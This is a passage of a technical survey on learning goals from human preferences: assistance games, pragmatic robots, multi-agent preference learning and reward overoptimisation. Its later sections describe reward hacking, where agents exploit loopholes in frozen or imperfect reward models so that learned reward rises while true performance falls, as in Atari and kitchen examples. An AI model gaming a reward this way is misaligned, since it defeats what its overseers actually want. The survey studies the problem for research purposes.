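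The assistant needed memory to be useful. In a separate test, it built 25.2% of the house with memory, but its net contribution without memory was −0.6%, because wrong blocks count against it. This supports the earlier suspicion that the agents in Bhambri and colleagues' experiments struggled with a human who had several plans partly because they had no memory of what she had just done.

The choice of simulated human also affected how well the assistants performed. Models trained purely to earn reward built far too fast. One had finished 79% of a house after three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Clones trained on recordings of five people were too slow, finishing 71% of the house after 20 minutes compared with 95% for people. A combination of cloning and search came close to people's pace and seemed to produce the best assistants, while the purely reward-driven models produced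 the worst.

In the final study, 16 people each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others of the same kind.

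Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an assistant trained on preferences in their study. They argue that the standard method assumes a single agent, and that people can hardly judge a single move, such as a step left instead of up. Comparing longer clips would avoid the second problem, as Bhambri and colleagues' work shows. Laidlaw and colleagues' study therefore does not show whether inferring the goal from actions works better than learning it from comparisons.

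To use this method under restricted reward access, a designer would have to replace the dataset of houses with a description of the range of things the human might want. That may be easier than writing down her exact reward, but it is still difficult when nobody can specify the reward.

### When a move is also a message

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a much smaller problem, in which one move can reveal what the human wants. Starting from a stack of two blocks, the human adds one block and then the robot adds another. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

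Suppose that the human wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 20%. She puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would also have started at the side half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top instead, it adds a block at the side and completes the tall shape anyway. She has no way to get what she wants. In general, if the robot starts with probability b for the wide shape, its belief can only rise to

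$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This stays below one half whenever b is less than one third, even if the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake.

A *pragmatic* robot considers why she chose this move over the others. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have shown it by starting on top, since the wide shape has no block there. A block at the side therefore signals the wide shape. Signaling doesn't reduce the reward in this game, because the tall shape needs both blocks and she can place either one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward, a single round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies. The computation grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player.

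However, the signal depends on a preference that can be very weak. A robot that never errs and ignores the possibility of teaching will complete the tall shape wherever the human starts, so someone who wants the tall shape has no reason to start on top. The paper therefore assumes that the human imagines a robot that sometimes errs. If this imagined robot has a rationality parameter of 1, starting on top is worth 0.44 points more to her than starting at the side, but with a parameter of 10 the difference is only 0.0025 points. A perfectly rational human would act on even the smaller difference, but a real one would hardly notice it. The paper checks its results on the block example by calculation, not with participants.

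Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. A *literal* human simply pursues the task, and a *pedagogic* human chooses moves that inform a robot. A literal robot assumes a literal human, while a pragmatic one assumes a pedagogic human. In the block game, with a 20% initial probability for the wide shape and robots that always choose their best reply, the expected scores are:

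| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot does worst with the literal human because she often starts the tall shape at the side, and the robot then finishes the wide one. Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds, possibly with ties, in every common-payoff game. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot raise the team's payoff. Then replacing the pedagogic human with a literal one cannot raise it either, because teaching, by definition, does not lower the payoff with a literal robot. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so switching back to the pragmatic robot cannot raise the payoff. They conclude that it is safer for the robot to assume the human is literal.

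The ranking compares final payoffs, but a designer also needs to know how much each wrong assumption lowers the payoff compared with the right one. In the table, both mistakes lower it by 0.4 points. If the wide shape has a starting probability of 30%, treating a pedagogic human as literal loses 0.6 points, while treating a literal human as pedagogic loses 0.1. At 10%, the losses are 0.2 and 0.7 points, respectively. Which robot is safer therefore depends on the game and on how many people teach.

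Data from people support the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 participants crossed grids with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. Some participants played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot had to work out which of eight reward functions each person had been given. The pragmatic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, was significantly less accurate with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better, but not significantly so. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person made no difference.

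Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this criticism by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control because it reacts more to what she does, however accurate its model of her is. This is true in the block game, where she can get either shape from the pragmatic robot and only the tall one from the literal robot. But she has to know the code to use that control. A person who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side gets the wide one, and has no further move to correct it.

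### A belief over rewards or a single fitted reward

An agent in an assistance game assigns a probability to each possible reward, whereas an agent trained on preferences usually fits a single reward function. The probabilities are useful only if the agent can still learn more about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot left to work alone after a demonstration does best by maximising its average estimate of the reward, and a single function equal to that average would produce the same behaviour.

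Suppose the robot in the paperclip example thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, so its best immediate choice is to make 50 of each item, worth 50 points. If it first finds out which value is correct, it can make 90 of the better item, worth 81 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for the answer is better than acting immediately if the answer arrives within about 48 timesteps. A robot that has fitted θ = 0.5 and treats it as certain expects to make the same 50 points' worth of items whether it waits or not, so it expects any delay to lower the discounted total.

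The same reasoning can make deferring to the human worthwhile. Suppose an old pot of soup is taking up space on the stove. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the human has abandoned it, so that emptying the pot gains 20 points, and a 40% chance that she still wants it, so that emptying it loses 40. The average is −4, so an agent that maximises the average without considering new information leaves the pot alone. An agent that assumes the most likely reward is correct empties it immediately. An agent that keeps both possibilities in mind can reach for the pot and pause to see whether the human stops it. If she always does so when she wants the soup, this is worth 0.6 × 20, or 12 points.

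Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary training on human feedback doesn't encourage an assistant to ask clarifying questions or hedge. An agent with a fitted reward can still be part of a system that asks, but a designer has to add features for this separately, such as PEBBLE's scheduled queries or RUNE's exploration bonus.

The value of asking or pausing also depends on how well the agent predicts the human's response. If she is busy and half the time doesn't notice the agent reaching for her soup, pausing is worth 4 points instead of 12. If she misses it more than three-quarters of the time, the agent should leave the pot alone. An agent that expects her always to object if she still wants the soup would take her silence as proof that she had abandoned it. The agent would then no longer be uncertain and would have no reason to defer to her, even though she may not have noticed.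 Giving a goal an initial probability of zero is even worse, because Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, whatever she does.

The human also may not yet know what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from experience how good each one is. In simulation, an assistant with the right model of her learning reduced regret for most of the learning rules tested. An assistant that assumed she already knew her preferences and erred only at random could do worse than no assistant. A cook trying a new recipe would mislead such an assistant, which would take each experiment as a sign of what she likes.

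*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes avoiding the problem by not estimating the reward. It warns that even a slightly wrong reward can make an assistant directly harmful, and develops an objective based on *empowerment*, which is roughly how much a person's actions influence what happens later. In the kitchen, such an agent might keep the counters clear and the ingredients within reach. It could do this without knowing which soup the human wanted, but it would have no particular reason to start cooking the soup.

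## Several agents trained on one learned reward

Several agents on a team may train on the same learned reward. In most research on such teams, the person who judges the agents' behaviour does not work alongside them, and her labels have to guide all of them at once.

Suppose two agents run the kitchen while she watches. In one clip, the first agent delivers a soup while the second walks back and forth against a counter. In the other, both stand still. She prefers the clip with the delivery, and her label raises the predicted reward for everything in it, including the second agent's pacing. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which agent, or which moment, was responsible for a result. A label doesn't identify the moment even when there is only one agent, and with several it doesn't identify the agent either.

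Agents trained on the true reward would have the same problem, because a delivery earns both of them 20 points even if only one did any work. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) describes the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that contributes little still gets high rewards because its teammates do well. Conversely, an agent that loads the pot correctly misses out on the 20 points if its teammate never serves the soup.

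### Training together and acting apart

A single agent could choose actions for the whole team, but five cooks with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions at every timestep, and each cook may see only part of the kitchen. If the cooks learn separately, each cook's environment keeps changing because the others are learning too.

The usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, the program uses every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations.

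*Value decomposition* is a common way to do this. Let $Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a)$ be the return the team can expect if it takes the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and plays well afterwards. Each agent $i$ also has a function $Q_i(o_i, a_i)$ of its own observation and action. The simplest version, called VDN, adds these up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a) = \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

QMIX combines the agents' values with a network, which is more flexible but must ensure that raising one agent's value never lowers the total. Under either method, if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team gets the joint action with the highest total. Five cooks with six actions each therefore need to compare only 30 values instead of 7,776.

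Training fits only the total, so each agent's share has to be inferred from how the total varies across many situations. If the team delivers just as often when the second agent stands still as when it paces, the two actions end up with the same value. Another method, COMA, makes this comparison directly by holding the other agents' actions fixed and subtracting the average value over one agent's alternatives from the value of its actual action. If the team's expected return is 12 with a cook's actual action and averages 12 over the alternatives, the cook gets no credit for that step, even if the team is doing well.

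### One label for the whole team

The most direct design keeps the joint labels that Bhambri and colleagues used and relies on the training method to assign credit. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits the reward with a Transformer, a type of network that can relate different moments and agents within a clip. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) trains on a fixed set of recorded pairs and learns the agents' values directly from the labels, without fitting a separate reward function.

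This works because values imply rewards. Let $V_{\text{tot}}(s)$ be the value of a state. A step's own reward is then whatever remains of the joint action's value after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

$$r(s, a) = Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\big]$$

If a joint action is worth 12 and the next state is worth 10 on average, then with γ = 0.99 the reward for that step must be 12 − 9.9, or 2.1. O-MAPL uses this difference in place of a reward in the Bradley–Terry model. The substitution loses no information, because each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q_{\text{tot}}$. But it doesn't make the goal easier to identify, because if two reward functions fit the labels equally well, so do their value functions.

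The value of a state depends on the values of the joint actions available there:

$$V_{\text{tot}}(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \exp\big(Q_{\text{tot}}(s, a)/\beta\big)$$

Here μ is the behaviour that produced the recordings, and β controls how closely the agents stay to it. Suppose two joint actions were equally common in the recordings and have values of 2 and 0. With β = 1, the state is worth 1.43, and the best policy picks the better action 88% of the time. A smaller β would bring this closer to 100%. Staying fairly close to the recorded behaviour makes sense because the agents can't try out other actions, and their values for joint actions missing from the recordings are guesses.

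O-MAPL builds $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $V_{\text{tot}}$ from weighted sums of the agents' own values. Bui and colleagues prove that with such sums, the objective, as a function of the agents' values, has no inferior local peaks where training could get stuck. Adding a second layer to the mixing network removes this guarantee, which in any case doesn't cover the weights of the neural networks that produce the values. Another term in the objective pulls each implied reward towards 1. This also fixes the constant that could be added to every reward without changing comparisons between recordings of equal length. If a task ends with success, a positive constant could encourage the agents to delay finishing, although staying close to the recordings limits this.

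Finally, each agent learns a policy by imitating its own recorded actions, with more weight on moments when the joint action was better than usual. All agents get the same weight at any one moment, so if one cook delivers while the other paces, the pacing counts as much as the delivery. Only recordings in which the second cook does something more useful can correct this.

The researchers tested O-MAPL on 19 tasks from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of units fights computer-controlled enemies, and on three simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. They found no multi-agent datasets with human labels, so they made labels in two ways. A rule preferred whichever clip came from the better of two collections of recordings, such as "good" over "poor". For StarCraft, the language model GPT-4o also judged the clips from descriptions of the units' health,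 positions and so on. Each StarCraft task had 2,000 pairs and each robot 1,000. Averaging the published StarCraft win rates over the 19 tasks gives:

| Method | Labels from the rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Same approach, agents' values added with equal weights | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Imitating the preferred clips | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Fitting a reward first, then training on it | 24.4% | 29.5% |
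| Each agent learning from the labels separately | 22.8% | 26.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning values directly and adding them up, and the learned weights add about three points. The method that fitted a reward first did no better on average than simple imitation, which is a poor result for the standard approach, though it comes from one implementation with a fixed dataset. On individual tasks, O-MAPL's lead is often small compared with standard deviations of around 20 points, and in a few cases the equal-weight version matched or beat it. On one of the hardest tasks, O-MAPL won only 4.5% of battles with the rule's labels. It led clearly on one of the three robots, with a return of 1,114 against 890 for the next best method.

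O-MAPL did better with GPT-4o's labels than with rule-based labels on 18 of the 19 StarCraft tasks. The rule marks down a well-played battle if it comes from the "poor" collection, while a language model can judge the battle itself. Results with either kind of label don't show how the method would do with a person who has her own idea of good teamwork.

A designer could replace the rule or GPT-4o with a person without changing O-MAPL. A later method by the same three researchers doesn't allow this substitution. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reads the environment's score at the end of each episode and treats the higher-scoring episode as preferred. Xia and Herrmann use "preference" to mean the weights that set how much each of several observed team rewards counts. Both methods need rewards from the environment during training, so neither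 works under restricted reward access.

### Comparing teammates with each other

A judge can also say which agent contributed more. *DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) uses these comparisons alongside the usual ones between whole clips. Language models supply the labels. The abstract reports significant improvements over earlier methods on StarCraft tasks.

In the clip with the pacing cook, one such label would resolve the confusion by marking the agent with the soup as the one that did more. Comparing agents within one episode also holds the situation fixed, so neither agent gets credit for an easier start.

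Labels that compare teammates work best when the teammates are alike. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* that these labels mean little when agents have different roles, observations or actions. If one cook can only load the pot and the other can only serve, every soup needs both, so there is no good answer to which cook contributed more. Any answer would also be of limited use to the first cook, which needs feedback on whether it could have loaded the pot better.

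Ranking teammates could also encourage rivalry. If each cook trained only on its own rank and the judge favoured whoever delivered the finished soup, both might rush for it and leave the next pot empty. The comparisons between whole clips should discourage this if they carry enough weight in training.

### A separate teacher for each agent

Mu and colleagues propose MAGPIE, a method that gives each agent its own teacher. The teacher compares pairs of clips and picks the one in which its agent contributes better. A cook who loads the pot is compared only with itself, so the teachers don't have to weigh one role against another.

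From each teacher's labels, the program fits a local reward $\hat r^i(s, a)$ using the Bradley–Terry model. The local reward still takes the full state and everyone's actions as input, since whether it helps to load the pot depends on what the others are doing. The program adds the local rewards together,

$$\hat r(s, a) = \sum_i \hat r^i(s, a)$$

and trains all the agents on the sum with QMIX. The training loop is otherwise like PEBBLE's. Each round asks every teacher about 300 pairs, so a team of three needs 900 labels per round. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots needed about 700 in total.

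Adding the rewards could backfire if something that pleases one teacher does more harm to another agent's work. Mu and colleagues therefore assume that it never does: whenever a change by one agent raises its own local reward, the others together lose less than that agent gains. To encourage this, they add a penalty when a teacher prefers one clip but the summed reward ranks the other higher:

$$\max\big(0,\ \hat R(\text{rejected clip}) - \hat R(\text{preferred clip})\big)$$

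Here $\hat R$ is the discounted total of the summed reward over a clip. The penalty can change the learned reward but not the task. Suppose a teacher likes its cook to stay at the stove, where it blocks a colleague and sets the team back more than it gains. The penalty then pushes the summed reward to favour this too, which hides the conflict between the teacher's preference and the team's interest. The penalty's weight in the experiments was small, and removing it caused slight instability late in training but otherwise made little difference.

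Mu and colleagues compared MAGPIE with QMIX trained on the true reward. In three small simulated tasks, agents had to spread out over landmarks, guide a teammate to a target by sending signals, or each reach a target using partial information. A fourth task simulated a phone production line with three stations that each choose a speed. Averaged over five runs, MAGPIE's final returns were close to QMIX's on all four tasks, though slightly lower on the landmark task. MAGPIE also performed about as well as QMIX when the researchers increased the landmark team from three agents to as many as six.

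Every teacher was a script that computed a hand-written score for its agent and preferred the clip with the higher total. At the first station of the production line, the score covers throughput, finished phones, overflowing buffers and energy use. The task's true reward is 0.5 for each finished phone, minus 1 for each unit of overflow and 0.02 for each unit of energy. Mu and colleagues count the scripts as an advantage because simple rules can replace expensive human labellers, but someone who can write three such scores could probably write the team reward. The experiments also don't show whether people could judge each agent separately.

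MAGPIE also outperformed two methods that learn from joint labels, but the comparison put those methods at a disadvantage. Whenever the agents' teachers disagreed about a pair, the researchers gave the joint methods a random label, to imitate an overwhelmed human judge. If three teachers answered independently, they would all agree on only a quarter of the pairs. A real judge might struggle with some of the rest, but would be unlikely to answer at random whenever one agent did better and another did worse. The true team reward would also have ranked the pairs on which the teachers disagreed.

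### When no agent can improve alone

Mu and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, MAGPIE's approach leads to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy. The team's return at such an equilibrium may be much lower than the best it could achieve.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing A and both choosing B are Nash equilibria. If both choose B and one agent switches to A, the team's reward falls from 6 to 0, so no teacher who cares about the team would prefer the change. The agents could reach 10 only by switching together.

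Theorem 1 in the paper concerns an idealised procedure that tries new policies for one agent at a time and keeps a change if that agent's teacher prefers it. If both agents start with B, the procedure stops immediately, with a return of 6. If the first agent starts with A and the second with B, the result depends on which agent goes first. The first agent would switch to B, giving a return of 6, while the second would switch to A, giving 10. The theorem also assumes that a teacher prefers a change exactly when it raises the whole team's expected return. Each teacher therefore has to judge the effect on the whole team, which separate teachers were meant to avoid.

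Theorem 2 comes closer to the real algorithm. It says that if the program has learned the local rewards perfectly, any joint policy that maximises their sum is a Nash equilibrium for the team reward. This sounds safer, because the maximum covers all joint policies, including those in which both agents switch. If each teacher's reward were half the team reward, the maximum would indeed be A and A. But the assumptions only require the teachers to agree with the team about changes by one agent, and they leave open how a teacher compares A and A with B and B. In this example, the team reward is three times the first local reward plus the second:

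| Choices | First local reward | Second local reward | Sum | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| B and B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the agents don't randomise, these numbers satisfy all seven of the theorem's assumptions. The sum is highest when both agents choose B, so a team that maximises it perfectly earns 6 and has a regret of 4. The theorem still holds, because both agents choosing B is a Nash equilibrium.

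The example doesn't affect Theorem 3, which concerns learning rather than coordination. Under this theorem, unlimited labels covering all relevant situations determine each local reward up to scale and an added constant. The scale of a single reward doesn't affect the best policy, but it matters when the program adds several rewards together. Suppose a change gains 3 points by the first agent's reward and loses 2 by the second's. If the second reward is learned at twice its proper scale, the total falls from +1 to −1 and training rejects the change. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this could happen just because the second teacher made fewer mistakes. If the teachers were people with different aims, the scales would also determine whose wishes counted most.

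Theorem 4 covers limited data and assumes the same scale for every teacher. If each of the $n$ local rewards has an error of at most $\varepsilon_r$, then in a Nash equilibrium for the learned reward, an agent that changes its policy alone can gain at most

$$\frac{2 n \varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

With three agents, an error of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 60 points. It measures the gain by the sum of the teachers' rewards, which may differ from the team reward, as the table shows. It also does not cover what the agents could gain by changing together.

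Only Theorem 5 guarantees the best joint policy for the learned reward. It covers a simplified version of QMIX that adds the agents' values, as VDN does, and it assumes that the best joint policy's values are such a sum. This assumption fails in the two-choice game, even if the learned reward equals the team reward. If $Q_{\text{tot}}$ were a sum, the values of the two matching choices would have the same total as the values of the two mismatches, but the matches total 16 and the mismatches total 0. QMIX's more flexible network can't represent the game either, because A is the better choice for one agent only when the other also chooses A.

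What the agents learn in such a game depends on their early choices. Suppose the program fits a sum to recorded games in which each agent chose A independently with probability $p$. On average, an agent that chose A received $10p$ and one that chose B received $6(1-p)$. The fitted value of A is higher only if $p$ is above 3/8. Below that, both agents learn to choose B, which makes A rarer in later data.

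These are limits on what the theorems guarantee, and MAGPIE may do better in practice. Its teachers compare clips of any recent behaviour, so they may see a clip of A and A next to a clip of B and B. Someone judging the whole team would prefer the one worth 10.

### Recordings of one agent departing from the plan

The judge can compare the two plans only if the data contain both. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study which recordings a program needs to find a Nash equilibrium from labels alone, in games whose players may have different rewards. They prove that the recordings must cover both the equilibrium and *unilateral deviations*, in which one player does something else while the others keep to the plan. Their experiments, which include Overcooked, support this but use labels simulated from returns.

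In the kitchen, for example, if every recording shows both cooks following the plan, the labels contain no information about what happens when one of them leaves it. The fitted reward for that case is a guess, and if it is too high, the agents will leave the plan to collect it.

Covering these departures takes far less data than covering every joint action. In a single situation, five cooks with six actions each have 7,776 joint actions, but only 25 of them differ from the planned one by a single cook's action. The number of these departures grows in proportion to the size of the team, while the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

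When a team shares one reward, the recordings may not need to cover as much behaviour. If a program trains the agents centrally and assumes the worst about anything the recordings don't show, good coverage of the best joint plan could be enough, because no agent can gain by leaving that plan when all have the same payoff. The preference labels would still have to come from comparing the plan with other behaviour. Training an ordinary reward network also doesn't include this pessimistic assumption, so examples of agents departing from the plan remain a useful safeguard.

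*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of coverage. The program needs recordings of many situations to learn how the environment works. To learn the reward, it also needs pairs whose clips differ in the relevant features, because a label depends only on the difference between the clips. For example, the program can't learn what a clean bowl is worth if both clips in every pair contain two clean bowls on the counter, even if the recordings show how bowls get there.

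A designer can arrange departures by the agents, for example by making one of them act at random for a while. A human teammate's departures are harder to obtain, as with the cook who always took the bowl. Departures by one player at a time also may not lead to a better plan. In the two-choice game, recordings of both agents choosing B, together with every departure by a single agent, satisfy Zhang and colleagues' condition for that equilibrium, but none of them shows both agents choosing A.

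## What happens when the learned reward is optimised

Training an agent on a learned reward searches for behaviour to which the reward network gives high reward. The search can find good behaviour, but it also finds states that the network overvalues, and the agent then visits those states as often as it can. The agent tends to avoid states that the network undervalues, so it may miss something useful.

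*Overoptimisation* begins when further gains in learned reward come with losses in team reward. *Reward hacking* often means the same thing, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the term only when the trained policy earns less true reward than a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy earns 100 points of team reward per shift. An agent trained from that policy rises to 160 points, then falls to 120 as its learned reward keeps increasing. The agent has overoptimised, but it hasn't hacked the reward in the stricter sense because it still earns more than the reference policy.

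### A rare state with a large error

Suppose the recorded kitchen shifts contain one 20-point delivery every 50 timesteps, so the team earns 0.4 points per timestep. The network predicts every reward correctly except in one state, where the agent stands in a corner holding an empty dish. This state occurs once in a thousand timesteps and is worth nothing, but the network predicts 100 points for it, perhaps because the few clips that include it happened to end in deliveries. The average error is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points per timestep.

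The best policy under this learned reward is to take a dish to the corner and stay there. The agent then collects 100 points of learned reward per timestep, while the team earns only what the human can deliver by herself. The earlier bound on regret depends on the largest error in any state, not on the average error. Here the largest error is 100, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

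Testing the network on new comparisons would hardly reveal the problem. If clips last 25 timesteps and visits to the corner are scattered, about 5% of pairs include one. The network always ranks the clip with the corner higher, which is correct for about half of these pairs, so it gets about 97.5% of new comparisons right. Tien and colleagues' networks were similarly accurate on new comparisons, but the policies they produced mostly failed.

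How much harm the error does depends on how hard the agent optimises. In *best-of-N*, a simple way to optimise, the agent draws N plans from existing behaviour and carries out the one with the highest learned reward. If one plan in a thousand is badly overvalued, the chance of drawing at least one such plan is 1% when N is 10, 10% when N is 100, 63% when N is 1,000 and 99% when N is 5,000.

Ordinary noise in the predictions is less dangerous. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, plans that score 10 points above average on the learned reward are, on average, 5 points above average on the true one. The agent gets less than it expected, but a higher learned reward still goes with a higher true one. The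 true reward falls only if some errors are more extreme than this noise or more systematic, like the one in the corner.

### What a small average error guarantees

Fitting a network to labels keeps its error small on average over the data. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how little this guarantees by itself. In their setting, a language model gives a single response to a prompt. The designer has a reward model whose squared error, averaged over the language model's own responses, is ε². They then compare the chosen response with what some better policy π\* would do. The guarantee depends on how well the original policy π₀ *covers* the better one:

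$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If π\* always gives a response that π₀ gives once in a thousand times, C is 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method of choosing a response, and every achievable C of at least 16, there is some true reward and some reward model with average squared error ε² for which

$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

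The kitchen example shows where this comes from. Suppose ordinary plans are worth 50 points, and the network gives 100 to a plan that makes up one in a thousand of those recorded. With an average squared error of 10, that plan could be worth either 100 or nothing, since an error of 100 on one plan in a thousand adds 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the average. An agent loses 50 points if it picks the plan and the plan is worth nothing, or if it avoids the plan and the plan is worth 100. An agent that decides by tossing a coin loses 25 on average in either case, which equals the bound for C = 1,000 and ε² = 10.

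The theorem covers one-step problems with bounded rewards. These are a special case of longer tasks, so no general guarantee for longer tasks can be better. The result holds however the designer optimises. A small average error is enough only if the data contain plenty of the behaviour the agent should learn.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. Optimisation changes the agent's behaviour, so the agent comes to rely on the model in situations unlike those in the data that supported it.

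### Reward models that stopped updating

The simplest way to cause this mismatch is to stop collecting labels while the agent keeps training. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 by gathering all the labels at the start. On the Atari games they used 5,500 synthetic labels and three runs. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The network had learned only part of the true reward, probably because an untrained player loses many points and scores few, so the early clips contained little evidence about scoring.

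Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more demanding test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents on nine Atari games for 50 million steps, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. A script answered most of the comparisons, and new labels kept arriving during training. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

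The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The learned reward kept rising as the agent found loopholes, while the actual score fell sharply. The published curves cover one run per game, so they show that this happens but not how often.

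An earlier agent had already succeeded using these frozen models. The labelled clips came from that agent's behaviour, so the labels covered the states it passed through as it learned to play well. A new agent takes a different route and reaches states that nobody has judged. In a team, a learned reward that worked for one agent may therefore not be safe for its replacement, even with the same human and the same task.

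Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent reward hacking while labels kept arriving. They did see the score drop temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

### How far to optimise

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Using people to judge the responses would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of language-model responses. They kept back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of these smaller models.

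They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the original one. This is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes its own choices than the original did. A policy that always does what the original did once in a thousand times has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning:

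$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

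Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, without a reward network, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

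Recent work links the safe amount of optimisation to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that an agent can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the original policy is at most K:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M different options, so the labels can identify, at most, the best of those. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9. More labels therefore help, but with diminishing returns. The formula also suggests increasing the amount of optimisation, K, roughly in line with log M, since going further brings no more gain and risks overoptimisation.

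If this held exactly for a team, doubling the labels from 700 to 1,400 would raise the limit by about 5%. It probably doesn't, because the derivation treats the true rewards of different options as independent. A reward network learns something about other deliveries from a judgement of one, and the model represents this only through a single number for how far labels carry over between prompts.

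Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments are strong evidence that extra labels bring rapidly diminishing gains, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human labels and trained policies to future work.

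### A decline that nobody measures

In all these experiments, the researchers could detect the decline because they had the true score or a stand-in for it. Under restricted reward access, a designer can see only the learned reward during training, and it keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to choose the best N for each reward model, but a designer without a true score would have to guess where the peak was.

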